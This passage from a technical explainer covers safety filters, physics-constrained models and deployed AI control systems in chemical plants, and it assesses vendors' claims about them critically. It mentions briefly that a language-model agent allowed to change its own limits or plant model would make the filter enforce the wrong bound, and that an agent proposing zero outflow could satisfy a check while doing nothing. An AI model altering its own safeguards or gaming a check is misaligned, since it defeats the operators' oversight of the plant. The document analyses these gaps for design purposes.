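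As *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out, the usual barrier filter also does not account for how the present correction affects those needed later, so a tiny change now may lead to a large one in ten minutes.

Engineers also have to define "closest". If an agent proposes a temperature and a flow together, a change of five degrees counts the same as a change of five kmol an hour until an engineer assigns them weights. Some supervisory actions have no intermediate values. A filter can change an outflow of 200 to 174, but a spare pump is either started or left off. The filter can only accept or reject actions like that, as a validator does.

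### Learning behind a safety mechanism

The clearest chemical example of correcting an AI agent's actions uses a reinforcement-learning system with no language model. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Safety Mechanism for Industrial Process Control*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the system to run a simulated distillation column that purifies ethylene glycol. Such a system learns by trying actions, more or less at random at first, so early in training it can easily bring the column into a dangerous state.

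The system consists of five cooperating agents, each with one quantity to adjust:

- the steam that heats the bottom of the column
- the reflux returned to the top
- the product drawn from the bottom
- the product drawn from the side
- the temperature of the side product after cooling

A safety mechanism uses the liquid level at the bottom of the column and the purity of the glycol to correct the agents' actions before the column receives them. The agents then train on a record of past actions and their results, which includes both the original and the corrected actions.

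The tank example shows why both values are useful. The agent requests an outflow of 200, the filter applies 174, and the tank ends at 17.6 kmol. If the record contained only the 200, the agent would learn that an outflow of 200 lowers the contents by 2.4 kmol, when it would really lower them by 5. With only the 174, it would learn correctly how the tank behaves but not that its request had been unsafe. Liu and colleagues use the information about corrections to restrain later changes to the agents' behaviour. They also limit how far each update can move an agent from its previous behaviour, a technique called relative entropy regularisation.

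After 40 days of training, the system produced 5.72% more than human operation, and its mean net profit was 49.26% higher. Purity stayed within its limit throughout. The extra output could account for the whole profit gain if costs stayed the same and the plant's profit had been about 12% of its revenue. Lower steam use could also have contributed.

These results are good for a simulation, but they are compared only with manual operation, and a well-tuned model predictive controller would be a harder test. The purity record is also an observation from the runs, not a proof like the one a barrier function provides. The mechanism covers one level and one quality limit, so a real column would still need other protection, such as against excess pressure. However, *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization* (2023) extends a similar algorithm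 that the Japanese automation company Yokogawa had already applied in a real chemical plant.

### When the proposals come from a language model

A filter's guarantee applies to a language model without new mathematics. Whether the model outputs an outflow of 200 or 20,000, the barrier filter applies 174. Du and Chan write that such filters cap the effect of a language model's error, whatever its source. The stability template described at the start needs an estimate of how often large errors occur, which is hard to get because a language model's confidence can be just as high when it is wrong. With the filter, safety does not depend on that estimate, provided the filter's own model, measurements and barrier function are right.

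The filter also works well with slow models because it runs at every control step and keeps correcting the old command while the language model is still working on the next one. In the tank, the filter reduces a single request for 200 to 174, then 167, then 162, without a new command from the agent.

Nobody has proved that the whole arrangement is safe. According to Du and Chan, the separate mechanisms exist but have yet to be combined in one system with a guarantee that covers everything from the language model to the plant. One gap is that their general scheme lets a language model set limits and operating modes as well as targets. If the model changes the tank's low limit from 12 to 5 kmol, the filter will enforce 5 kmol. Engineers would have to stop the agent from changing the limits, the plant model and γ.

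The guarantee also does not cover whether the plant makes any product. An agent that always proposed an outflow of zero would satisfy the tank's barrier condition at every step. The tank would eventually overflow unless a second barrier function covered the high limit.

Language models have been tested with corrective filters mainly on drones. Du and Chan describe SwarmGPT, in which a language model writes the choreography for a group of drones and an optimiser corrects the flight paths. They consider this division of work the only one that gives multi-agent systems a real safety guarantee today. In factories, "safety filter" can mean a weaker check, such as the one in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), which simulates a language model's proposals and then approves or rejects them.

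No one seems to have published a test of a least-change filter on a language model's proposals for a chemical process. The closest work is Rosenthal's, on a distillation column. When the simulation check described earlier blocks the model's purity targets, the software sends the last targets that passed. This replaces the proposal with a definite command, though not the safe command nearest to it.

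In the runs where the model abandoned the specification, it mistook a disturbed purity for a new specification and moved its target a little further from the correct value every five minutes. The check contained this drift, cutting the 95th percentile of the accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77 at the operating point where the model abandoned the specification most often. But the check accepted the early targets because each was safe for the next 30 minutes, and by the time it blocked one, the last accepted target was already wrong. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined for recovery returned to the specification within the hour. In one batch, 7 of the 48 blocked proposals were the model's attempts to return to the specification, although this did not happen again when Rosenthal repeated the runs. A least-change filter would also have accepted the early targets because they were inside the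 envelope.

The leaking reflux drum in *OperAItor* would make a good first test. A barrier filter on the product valve would have closed the valve even though the agent had lowered the level setpoint, but according to the earlier mass balance, the drum would still have lost 27 kmol an hour. To keep the drum from emptying, the filter would also need control of the reflux and a model that included the leak.

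## Building physical laws into the model itself

A safety filter corrects a command after a model has produced it. Engineers can also change the model itself so that its predictions and plans obey physical laws from the start. Most models built this way are neural networks that output numbers, such as flows and temperatures, instead of text.

A hypothetical distillation column receives 100 kmol of feed an hour and splits it into distillate, which leaves at the top, and bottoms, which leave at the base. A model predicts 75 kmol of distillate and 29 kmol of bottoms an hour. If the amount of liquid in the column is constant, this is impossible, because the two flows total 104 kmol, more than the feed.

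*Physics-Constrained Machine Learning for Chemical Engineering* (Mukherjee and Zavala, 2025) distinguishes three remedies for model outputs that violate physical laws. Engineers can penalise violations during training, force every output to satisfy the balance equations, or write the known equations into the model and let it learn only what those equations leave out.

### Penalising impossible answers

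A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The penalty adds a second term to it:

loss = λ_d × L_d + λ_p × L_p

L_d is the squared error on the training data, L_p is the squared violation of the physical equations, and the two λs are weights that an engineer chooses.

Suppose the column's flow meters are slightly off, so that the training data themselves show 75 and 29. For this one case, the loss is smallest at a compromise between the data and the balance, which leaves an imbalance of

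4 × λ_d / (λ_d + 2λ_p)

With equal weights, that is 1.3 kmol an hour. It falls to 0.19 if physics has ten times the weight of the data and to 0.02 with a hundred times, but it never reaches zero. A huge weight can also cause problems in training. Mukherjee and Zavala note that badly matched terms can make training slow, sensitive to its settings and less accurate.

The penalty also acts only during training. If the training data stop at a feed of 110 and the plant later runs at 130, nothing limits the imbalance. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) considers this a particular problem when engineers connect models of several process units. If the models of ten units in a row each predict 1% more material leaving than entering, the predicted output of the last unit is about 10% too high.

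### Forcing every output to balance

A hard constraint adds a fixed last step, called a projection, that moves each output to the nearest one that satisfies the law. For linear balances the step is a formula, which Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026), in *PL-KKT-hPINN*, derive in a slightly more general form:

y = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b)

Here ŷ is the prediction, y is the corrected version, and By = b is the balance. For the column, B adds the two product flows and b is the feed, so the bracket on the right is 104 − 100 = 4. BBᵀ is 2, and each flow falls by half of the excess:

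distillate = 75 − 2 = 73

bottoms = 29 − 2 = 27

The feed stays at 100 because it is an input. If the projection could also change the feed, it would return 101.3, 73.7 and 27.7, which balance, but the feed value would no longer match the meter reading.

The balance now holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, but the individual flows may still be wrong. If the true values are 70 and 30, the error in the distillate falls from 5 to 3, but the error in the bottoms rises from 1 to 3. The combined error, measured as a distance, falls from 5.1 to 4.2. That distance can't increase as long as the balance itself is correct, but someone who needs only the bottoms flow gets a worse estimate in this case.

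If the feed meter reads 100 when the true feed is 104, the original prediction may have been exactly right, and the projection has made it wrong. The projection also hides the imbalance of 4, which suggests that the model is working in conditions unlike its training data or that an instrument is wrong. The corrected values, 73 and 27, add up to 100 and show no sign of a problem. It would make sense to record the size of every correction and alert someone when it grows.

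The formula can also produce negative flows. It changes a prediction of 104 and 2 to 101 and −1, which balances exactly but includes a negative flow. Preventing this requires an inequality constraint, and the software then generally has to solve a small optimisation problem.

Mohammadi and colleagues point out that most relationships in chemical engineering, such as enthalpy balances and reaction rates, are nonlinear. In the reactor from the earlier examples, the cooling water removes 420 kW, which is the flow times 4.2 times the temperature rise. If a model predicts a flow of 8 kg/s and a rise of 10 degrees, the product is only 336 kW. Applying the projection formula to a straight-line approximation of the heat balance changes these predictions to 9.22 kg/s and 10.98 degrees. The result is 425 kW, which is 5 kW too high because the approximation leaves out the product of the two corrections.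 Repeating the approximation and projection from the new values reduces the error to about 0.01 kW.

Many methods therefore repeat the correction until the remaining error is negligible. *Picard-KKT-hPINN* (2025) enforces atomic and enthalpy balances in a model of a reactor that makes methanol, and it was more accurate than an ordinary network when training data were scarce. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid the repetition by dividing the range of inputs into regions and using one linear formula in each. On a stirred-tank reactor, this greatly reduced violations while keeping the accuracy of an ordinary network. Because the linear formulas only approximate the true curve, the guarantee is also approximate.

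### Learning only what the equations leave out

A grey-box model calculates part of its answer from equations and learns the rest from data. In one of the forms that Mukherjee and Zavala describe, it has two stages:

z = learned part(u)

y = equations(u, z)

The inputs u might be temperatures and flows, and z might be a reaction rate that nobody has measured well. The equations then calculate the outputs y from the rate. In a project by the German research institute Fraunhofer ITWM and the chemical company BASF, the physics of the distillation was well known but the reactions were only partly understood, so the project used historical plant data to fill the gaps. Fraunhofer ITWM calls such partial knowledge typical in industry.

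The built-in equations still hold on unfamiliar inputs, but the learned part may be badly wrong. Suppose the reactor's heat balance is built in, and a network learns the reaction rate from data between 140 and 150 °C. The reaction gives off 210 kW at 140 °C and 420 kW at 150 °C. If the network extends this trend in a straight line, it predicts 840 kW at 170 °C. But the real rate doubles with every 10 degrees, so the same mixture would give off 1,680 kW. The model conserves energy exactly, but it predicts only half of the heat that the cooling has to remove.

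If engineers write the exponential form of the rate into the equations and let the model learn only the constants, the prediction at 170 °C should be much better. Rebello, Nogueira and Knuutila (2026) report that building established viscosity correlations into a neural network reduced its errors outside the training range by orders of magnitude. How far engineers can trust a grey-box model beyond its data therefore depends on which part they leave it to learn.

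### Constraints in models that start from noise

The models described so far return one answer for each input. Diffusion and flow-matching models are generative, so they can produce many forecasts or plans for the same situation. A plan for the next hour might consist of 60 temperatures and 60 valve positions. A diffusion model starts with 120 random numbers and removes a little noise at each step until they resemble the plant's data. A flow-matching model learns a velocity that carries random numbers towards realistic ones and follows it in small steps.

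Training a generative model on data that obey a law does not teach it to obey the law exactly. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) adjusted collections of images to a standard brightness and trained diffusion models on them. The images the models generated rarely matched that brightness.

Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, project the sample after every step:

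x ← P(x + γ × s(x) + √(2γ) × ε)

Here x is the unfinished sample, s(x) is the learned direction towards more realistic data, ε is fresh noise, γ sets the size of the step, and P is the projection onto the constraint. In a path-planning test with two sets of obstacles, this method always found a path without collisions, while an ordinary diffusion model succeeded 77% of the time on one set and 53% on the other. Correcting only the finished path did not help. The method could also impose a law that contradicted the training data: after training on objects falling under Earth's gravity, it generated video frames in which they fell exactly as they would on the Moon.

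The method requires an extra calculation at every step, and its guarantee covers only convex constraints, meaning that every point between two permitted points is also permitted. The column's mass balance is convex. Flows of 73 and 27 add up to 100, as do flows of 63 and 37, and so does their midpoint, 68 and 32. The heat balance is not convex, because the midpoint between two permitted points can remove a different amount of heat. Water at 10 kg/s that warms by 10 degrees removes 420 kW, as does water at 5 kg/s that warms by 20 degrees, but water at the midpoint, 7.5 kg/s warming by 15 degrees, removes 472.5 kW.

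*Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (2025) warns that a projection can get stuck at a local optimum when the constraints aren't convex. Liang, Sun and Samaddar (2025) add in *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* that the constraint applies to finished samples. Forcing values that are still half noise to satisfy a heat balance can disrupt the steps that would have made them realistic.

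In *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025) project an estimate of the finished sample onto the physical constraints. At each step, their software runs the flow roughly to the end, corrects the result with one linear approximation, and returns along a straight path to the next step. After the last step, it solves the full projection if any constraint is still violated.

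They tested this on equations for heat, fluids and chemical reactions. The table gives the squared error of the average solution, in hundredths:

| System | No constraints | ECI | Physics-constrained flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 4.56 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes) | 16.5 | 5.23 | 4.59 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 2.92 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Much of the improvement comes from information about the system's starting state, which the two constrained methods imposed and the unconstrained model lacked. ECI, an earlier method that also fixes the starting state, is therefore the fairer comparison. In the reaction test, ECI violated the nonlinear mass balance by more than the unconstrained model did, while the method of Utkarsh and colleagues satisfied it to within rounding error. However, ECI reproduced the spread of possible solutions to the reaction problem more accurately,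 which would matter to an operator who wants to know how uncertain a forecast is.

Most of these methods can fail when the constraints are harder to satisfy. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, compared seven samplers on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, whose solutions are chaotic. Each sample had to match nonlinear measurements of a known solution at three moments. Only 0.8% of the samples from projected diffusion did so within the tolerance, and the best of the other existing methods reached 1%. The comparison did not include physics-constrained flow matching.

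The paper's own method produced samples that satisfied the constraint 82.7% of the time. It adjusts the noisy sample until the model's estimate of the finished sample satisfies the constraint, adds noise again, and repeats. This took 80 seconds, compared with 26 for the fastest method. More than one sample in six failed, so a plant would have to test every sample and discard the failures, but checking whether a finished sample satisfies an equation is much easier than producing one that does.

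Enforcing a constraint can also make samples less realistic. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) notes that quality often drops when a sampler enforces constraints that the model did not encounter in training. *Physics vs Distributions* (Baldan, Guardone and Liu, 2025) includes the physics in training instead. This keeps sampling fast but, like other training penalties, does not guarantee that each sample complies. *MintFlow* (October 2026) chooses one moment during sampling and looks for the smallest change there that will make the finished sample comply. In tests on images and physical systems, it stayed closer to the original model's output than competing methods did and satisfied the constraints about as well.

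### Physically possible and still unsafe

The corrected flows of 73 and 27 satisfy the mass balance at any pressure. The acetone column in *OperAItor* normally runs at 1.00 bar, and an interlock stops the plant at 1.35 bar. A plan with these flows at 1.40 bar therefore satisfies the mass balance but trips the plant.

Adding more laws does not solve this. Suppose 70 kmol of gas an hour enters a vessel and a plan lets out 65. The other 5 kmol stay inside, so the plan conserves mass. If the gas fills 100 cubic metres at 63 °C, the gas law gives a pressure rise of 1.4 bar an hour. If the vessel starts at 3.0 bar, it would reach a trip limit of 4.4 bar after an hour, even though the plan obeys both laws. A runaway reaction that bursts a vessel also conserves mass and energy throughout.

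Conservation laws rule out only physically impossible states, so a model that obeys them can still produce a dangerous one. Engineers choose safety limits such as trip settings and may lower them without any change in the physics, so the model needs these limits as separate constraints. The limits are inequalities, such as "stay below 1.35 bar". Physics-constrained flow matching handles only equalities, so it can't yet enforce them.

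*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) can enforce such a rule. It uses the barrier functions described earlier for safety filters, but applies them between successive denoising steps instead of successive moments in the plant. The first sample is random and probably violates the limit, so the barrier condition drives it into the permitted region before sampling ends. At each step, an optimiser finds the smallest change that meets the condition.

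In a maze test, Xiao and colleagues' method raised the time per step from 0.007 to 0.106 seconds, or from about two seconds to 27 over 256 steps. The time for this kind of optimisation can grow with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the length of a plan could multiply the time by eight. The method also requires each limit to be a known, smooth function, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between generating a safe path and making a machine follow it.

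That gap would be serious in a chemical plant. Suppose a model generates valve positions together with the pressures they should cause, and one pressure comes out at 1.40 bar when the limit is 1.35. A projection could change that number to 1.35 and leave the valves alone. The plan would then appear to satisfy the limit, but the column would still reach 1.40 bar. In a forecast, the same correction would be dangerous because it would remove the warning that the plant is about to trip. Physical laws should therefore be imposed on both forecasts and plans, but safety limits should be imposed only on plans, and only if equations tie the pressures to the valve positions.

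*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) provides such a link for robots. At every denoising step, model predictive control revises the plan using a model of how the robot moves. The method improved safety and success rates in simulations of a robot arm and in an experiment with a real one. Applying it to a chemical plant would require an equally good model of the plant's dynamics, and that model could also be used in an ordinary predictive safety filter.

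### Evonik's grey-box models in Marl and Antwerp

Some chemical plants already use grey-box models to advise operators. On 9 November 2026 Evonik Oxeno, which makes chemicals from hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms, announced that it had introduced them at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. Because these models make predictions and don't generate text, they can't refer to a valve that doesn't exist or misread a shift note, but they can still predict the wrong temperature.

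Conventional simulations of these processes are slow, and the composition of the feed keeps changing. Evonik therefore ran more than a million simulations in advance. The grey-box models are trained on the results and also include descriptions of the thermodynamics and reaction rates. They recommend operating conditions within seconds, with the aim of minimizing energy use while keeping the product within specification.

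Even a million simulations can leave large gaps in coverage. Spread evenly over six variables, they allow ten values of each, but over 12 variables they allow only about three. The gaps matter more in optimisation because, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, an optimiser may search the regions that the data cover poorly. The built-in thermodynamics should help there, but it would not help with faults that the simulations left out, such as a damaged tray or a fouled heat exchanger.

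Evonik's researchers described the method in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026, with applications to distilling 1-butene from a mixed feed and joining butenes into larger molecules. In late 2024, operators began using a dashboard based on the model for the distillation. *Chemical Processing* reports that daily steam consumption was 6% lower on average afterward, and the product still met its specification.

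The magazine says only that the dashboard "was associated with" this reduction. That caution is justified, because a before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the effect of the model's advice from the effects of changes in the feed, production rate or weather. Operators may also watch steam use more closely once a screen displays it. Switching the advice on and off in alternate weeks would give stronger evidence. Even so, a saving in a working plant is evidence that none of the simulated studies can provide.

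The steam figure measures efficiency and is weak evidence of safety. In the published method, operators review each recommendation before they change anything, so they can reject one whose calculations balance but leave out a noisy pump or a relief valve under repair. Evonik is now developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems. Operators would then lose the chance to object before a change is made, and the plant would need another way to catch these mistakes.

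## AI that controls working plants in Saudi Arabia and China

A few plants already let AI send commands without an operator's approval, a step Evonik is preparing for. In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its AI agents were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In China, the automation company SUPCON sells a pretrained model of plant data that works directly with its control system. Both companies report savings, but they have published much less about what stops a bad command.

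### How the agents at Fadhili learn

The agents run the unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. A liquid amine absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the amine to drive them out so the plant can reuse it. Using less amine and steam saves money, but using too little leaves toxic hydrogen sulphide in the product.

Yokogawa's agents learn by reinforcement learning, like those on the simulated glycol column. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of test problems for process control, describes the cycle: an agent observes the state of the process, makes a control move and receives a reward. It learns to maximise the total

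return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. For an acid-gas unit, an engineer might define a reward that falls when the gas becomes less pure or steam use rises. How much each counts is a safety decision as well as an economic one.

The algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa developed it in 2018 with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Dynamic policy programming changes an agent's behaviour gradually, an idea that *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) also builds on. In its basic form,

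new probability of a move ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value)

where η sets how far one update can go. Suppose an agent has been closing a valve slightly 20% of the time, leaving it alone 60% of the time and opening it slightly 20% of the time. It now estimates the values of these moves at 0, 1 and 2. With η = 0.5, the new probabilities are about 12%, 57% and 31%. Opening the valve becomes more likely, but one estimate, which may be wrong, doesn't take over the agent's behaviour.

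The "factorial" part evaluates each valve's moves separately. Ten valves with three possible moves each have 59,049 combinations, but only 30 individual moves to evaluate. The "kernel" part estimates the value of a new state from similar states the agent has already encountered. Together, they let the agent learn quickly. Yokogawa's *Reinforcement Learning AI Drives Chemical Processing* reports only 30 learning trials for a Japanese distillation column.

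These agents learn from rewards which actions work, rather than learning to reproduce text or plant records, so they are not generative models. An FKDPP agent can adjust only a fixed set of valves or setpoints, but it can still set one wrongly.

### The safeguards and the savings

Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and assessed their reliability. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the engineers also tested how the agents behaved near the process limits and during a wide range of disturbances. They then introduced the agents in three phases, section by section, until the agents controlled the core of the unit.

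Engineer Live describes FKDPP as working without predefined models. The algorithm itself needs no equations for the plant, but the simulator does. If the simulated amine absorbed 5% more hydrogen sulphide than the real amine, the agents would learn to circulate too little amine. The magazine also writes that the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training. In its own definition, Yokogawa claims this only "to a certain extent".

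The agents send commands through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's ordinary control system. The plant's existing interlocks remain in place, so they can override the agents, as in the simulated acetone plant. Yokogawa has not said how far the agents may move each valve before an interlock acts, or how often this has happened.

The reported savings are 10% to 15% of the amine and steam and around 5% of the power. Operators also intervene much less, and the process is more stable. Yokogawa called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was under way. It did not give the comparison period, the production rate or the purity of the treated gas. Purity matters most, because a unit can save steam by cleaning the gas less thoroughly.

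### Four years on a column in Japan

Yokogawa has a longer record at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. On one distillation column, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Neither ordinary controllers nor more advanced ones had done this well. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article Yokogawa sponsored, gives the fullest account of what followed.

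After training in a simulator, the AI spent six months as an adviser. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. If the AI's behaviour was hard to explain, engineers went back to training it. They gave it direct control only after this advisory period, within rule-based limits and with all alarms and interlocks active. Operators could switch it off.

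Those six months must have produced something close to a measured rate of unsafe proposals, which the earlier reactor calculation lacked. But neither company seems to have published how many recommendations the operators refused, or why.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that operators called several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it themselves but asked first. An unfamiliar move can be a discovery or a mistake, and knowing what the column was doing when they called would help show which these were.

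ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). Steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control, and Control Global reports that the system has run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

Four years of operation is a lot of evidence for this field. If the AI makes a decision every 15 minutes, as the operators used to, it has made about 140,000 decisions in that time. If none of them was harmful, the true rate of harmful decisions is below about 1 in 47,000 with 95% confidence, which is lower than the 1 in 10,000 assumed for the reactor.

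It is still not enough to establish that accidents would be rare. A rate of 1 in 47,000 at that pace would mean up to 0.75 demands a year on the safety equipment, and the trip and relief valve in the reactor example could meet their target only with 0.02 or fewer. Showing that a column stays below 0.02 would take 150 years of operation without a demand, or one year without a demand on all of 150 similar columns. The count is also meaningful only if the model stays the same, but engineers revised this one in April 2022 and are working on a successor that should hold the level within 2% instead of 5%. Harmful commands that the rule-based limits stopped might also not have been counted as problems.

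### SUPCON's model of plant data

SUPCON's model is called TPT, for Time-series Pre-trained Transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, but TPT is trained on series of measurements, such as temperatures and flows. In the summary of its 2025 annual report, SUPCON (2026) lists TPT's functions as simulation, control, optimisation, prediction and evaluation. TPT forecasts process variables and the condition of equipment, and warns of abnormal behaviour. For example, at coal gasifiers run by the company Yitai in Inner Mongolia, it predicts composition and optimises the ratio of oxygen to coal.

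SUPCON has not published how its product turns a forecast into a control move. *Control Foundation Models across Changing Block Diagrams* (2026), which does not concern that product, describes a general way to do it by treating prediction and control as the same task of inferring unknown signals from known ones. The model forecasts by inferring future signals from past ones. For control, engineers can enter the temperature they want as if it were already known, and the model fills in the valve positions that would go with it.

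Plant records can mislead a model that works this way. Suppose an ordinary controller has always opened a reactor's cooling valve further as the temperature rose, so the records show the valve 40% open at 148 °C and 60% open at 152 °C. If the reactor were at 152 °C and the target were 148 °C, a model that had learned only this pattern would output 40%, reducing the cooling when the reactor is too hot. A better model would learn from the order of events that the temperature falls after the valve opens. But a well-run plant rarely makes large valve moves for no reason, so its records contain few clear examples of this effect.

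A mechanism model should catch such a mistake because it contains the heat balance. According to SUPCON's filing, the company's flagship project, at the chemical company Hubei Xingrui, combines TPT with a mechanism model. The filing does not explain what happens when the two disagree.

The filing also credits TPT's mixture-of-experts design with avoiding "machine hallucination". In this design, a router chooses a few of the network's many specialised parts to process each input. This can make a model more accurate and reduce the computing it needs, but it doesn't check the model's answers against conditions in the plant, and many language models with the same design still hallucinate.

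Agents built on TPT either recommend a change to the operator or automatically send a control command, which SUPCON's Universal Control System carries out. At a trade fair in Hanover, SUPCON (2026) presented this closed loop as a way to optimise output, energy use and safety "without manual intervention". SUPCON's *Bridging Sensing to Autonomy* (2026) also describes plants that execute decisions autonomously in real time. These descriptions omit most of what an engineer would ask about a validator: whether the commands are setpoints or valve positions, what range they may take, which program can refuse them, and what the plant does after a refusal.

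### The figures for Hubei Xingrui

Hubei Xingrui runs a chlor-alkali plant, which makes chlorine and caustic soda from salt. *拆解工业AI落地的三个关键命题* (Gu, 2026), an article in a Hangzhou newspaper, reports that SUPCON's system cut the plant's staffing from 260 to 80, its accident rate by 80%, unplanned shutdowns by 90% and maintenance labour costs by 75%. These are company claims, and no technical paper or inspection report seems to confirm them.

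The Chinese word for the staffing figure, *dingyuan*, means the number of posts a plant is supposed to have. The brokerage analysts Gai and Zou (2026) mention the reduction together with a saving of more than 40 million yuan in construction costs. This suggests that 260 may be the number of people a conventional plant would have needed, rather than the number who worked there before. SUPCON also makes a more modest general claim in its annual report, that its agents raise output per employee by 30% to 50%. Going from 260 to 80 people at the same output would raise it by 225%.

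The reported 80% drop in accidents is even harder to interpret without the number of accidents. It could be a drop from five to one. If the risk had not changed, six accidents over two equal periods would still split at least that favourably about 11% of the time. If the figure counts injuries, having 69% fewer people on site would cut injuries by 69% even if each person's risk stayed the same. The risk per person would then have fallen by 35% rather than 80%.

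Injury rates are also a poor indicator of the danger of a major release. The CSB found that BP's low injury rate at Texas City had given the company a false picture of its process safety before the explosion.

Other things were changing at the same time. Xinhua's *China reports decline in workplace accidents in Q1* (2026) gives a nationwide fall of 26.7% in a year, although the ministry's spokesman singled out chemicals as a continuing concern. Hubei Jijia Ecological Technology's *湖北兴瑞硅材料有限公司双氧水工艺升级及数字化示范项目环境影响报告书* (2024), an official environmental assessment, covers both a digital demonstration project and an upgrade of the hydrogen peroxide process at Xingrui. The hydrogen peroxide unit may be separate from the chlor-alkali plant, but if the two projects overlap, new equipment could explain part of the improvement.

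Gu writes that China's Ministry of Emergency Management made the plant a demonstration site and that safety officials from 30 provinces and regions visited it. These visits are not evidence of measured safety results. SUPCON's annual report, whose accuracy its directors are legally liable for, calls the project a benchmark but gives no accident figures for it. SUPCON's *2025年中控技术环境、社会和公司治理（ESG）报告* (2026) states that its non-financial data come mainly from the company's internal systems and subsidiaries' statistics.

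The claims for other sites are mostly economic. At one petrochemical company, TPT cut the heating-up time of ethylene furnaces by 36.8% and raised the yield per furnace by 0.373%. These improvements are expected to bring in over 15 million yuan a year, and the expected gain at the Zhenhai refinery is 40 million yuan a year.

CFi.CN's *中控技术AI工厂落地提速 生态壁垒加速价值释放* (2026), which draws on a broker's research, reports one figure relevant to safety, a 50% to 90% reduction in alarms at customers including Wanhua Chemical. Fewer alarms can mean a steadier process, but widening the alarm limits or switching alarms off can produce the same reduction.

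### Systems that only advise

Honeywell's assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas leaves all decisions to operators. It monitors the delayed coking unit, which turns heavy residues into lighter products and coke, and warns of trouble before the alarms sound. BIC Magazine reports that in a pilot, the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm.

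An extra 12 minutes would triple the time the agent had to find a recovery plan in the earlier example of the overheating reactor. But the 12 minutes is an average over five events, and one of those warnings may have come too late. The published results also omit false warnings and missed events. If only five of 50 warnings were correct, operators would soon learn to ignore the assistant.

Fenghuo, an agent from the Chinese oil and chemical company Sinopec, acts more independently but apparently does not operate valves. It runs on Sinopec's Great Wall language model and has scientist, engineer, programmer and assistant roles. According to chemXplore's *Sinopec launches Fenghuo industrial AI agent*, it can retrieve company data, run process simulations and engineering calculations, write reports, and carry out multi-step tasks over several hours.

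Nothing in the published description of Fenghuo indicates that it can change a setpoint, though it may run software by itself. Sinopec describes it as taking part directly in production operations, but the examples are analysing how an oilfield is developing and optimising refinery processes, and the outputs are research and engineering results. Its mistakes could still affect a plant if an engineer adopted the result of a badly set-up simulation.

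The table shows what the companies have made public about each system:

| System | Who acts on the plant | Limits fixed outside the model | Rejected actions and near misses | Who measured the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FKDPP at Fadhili | AI agents | Existing interlocks and safety functions | Nothing published | Not stated; Yokogawa announced them as initial |
| FKDPP at Yokkaichi | One AI model; operators can stop it | Rule-based limits, alarms, interlocks | Calls from worried operators, but no counts | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa |
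| TPT at Hubei Xingrui | Agents, through SUPCON's control system | Not described | Accident rate down 80%, but no counts | Not stated; no outside audit published |
| Honeywell's assistant | Operators | Not needed for commands, since it sends none | Five forecasts; false and missed warnings not given | Not stated; Honeywell and TotalEnergies run the pilot |
| Fenghuo | Engineers, as far as described | Not described | Nothing published | No plant results published |

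The companies measure steam to within a few per cent because they pay for it. A control system could count blocked commands just as easily, since it already logs every command it receives. But a vendor that published a count of 200 blocked commands would look worse than one that reported none, even if the only difference was that it reported more honestly.

### When experienced operators leave

Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they weren't worried about the AI because they could always stop it and return to normal operation. In normal operation, however, operators adjusted those two valves by hand every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year across all shifts. The AI has now made these adjustments for more than four years, so anyone who joined the crew since it took over may never have run the column by hand. Operators need to keep practising manual control for the fallback to work.

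The same applies to alarms. In the reactor example, the operator mishandled one alarm in ten, and a cooling water failure led to an accident once in 20,000 years. If a smaller or less experienced crew mishandled half of them, an accident would happen once in 4,000 years with the same equipment. At Xingrui, dividing 80 people into four shift crews would put at most 20 on duty at a time, compared with 65 before. That may be enough on a quiet night, but during a chlorine leak the crew also has to isolate equipment, search for colleagues and guide the fire brigade.

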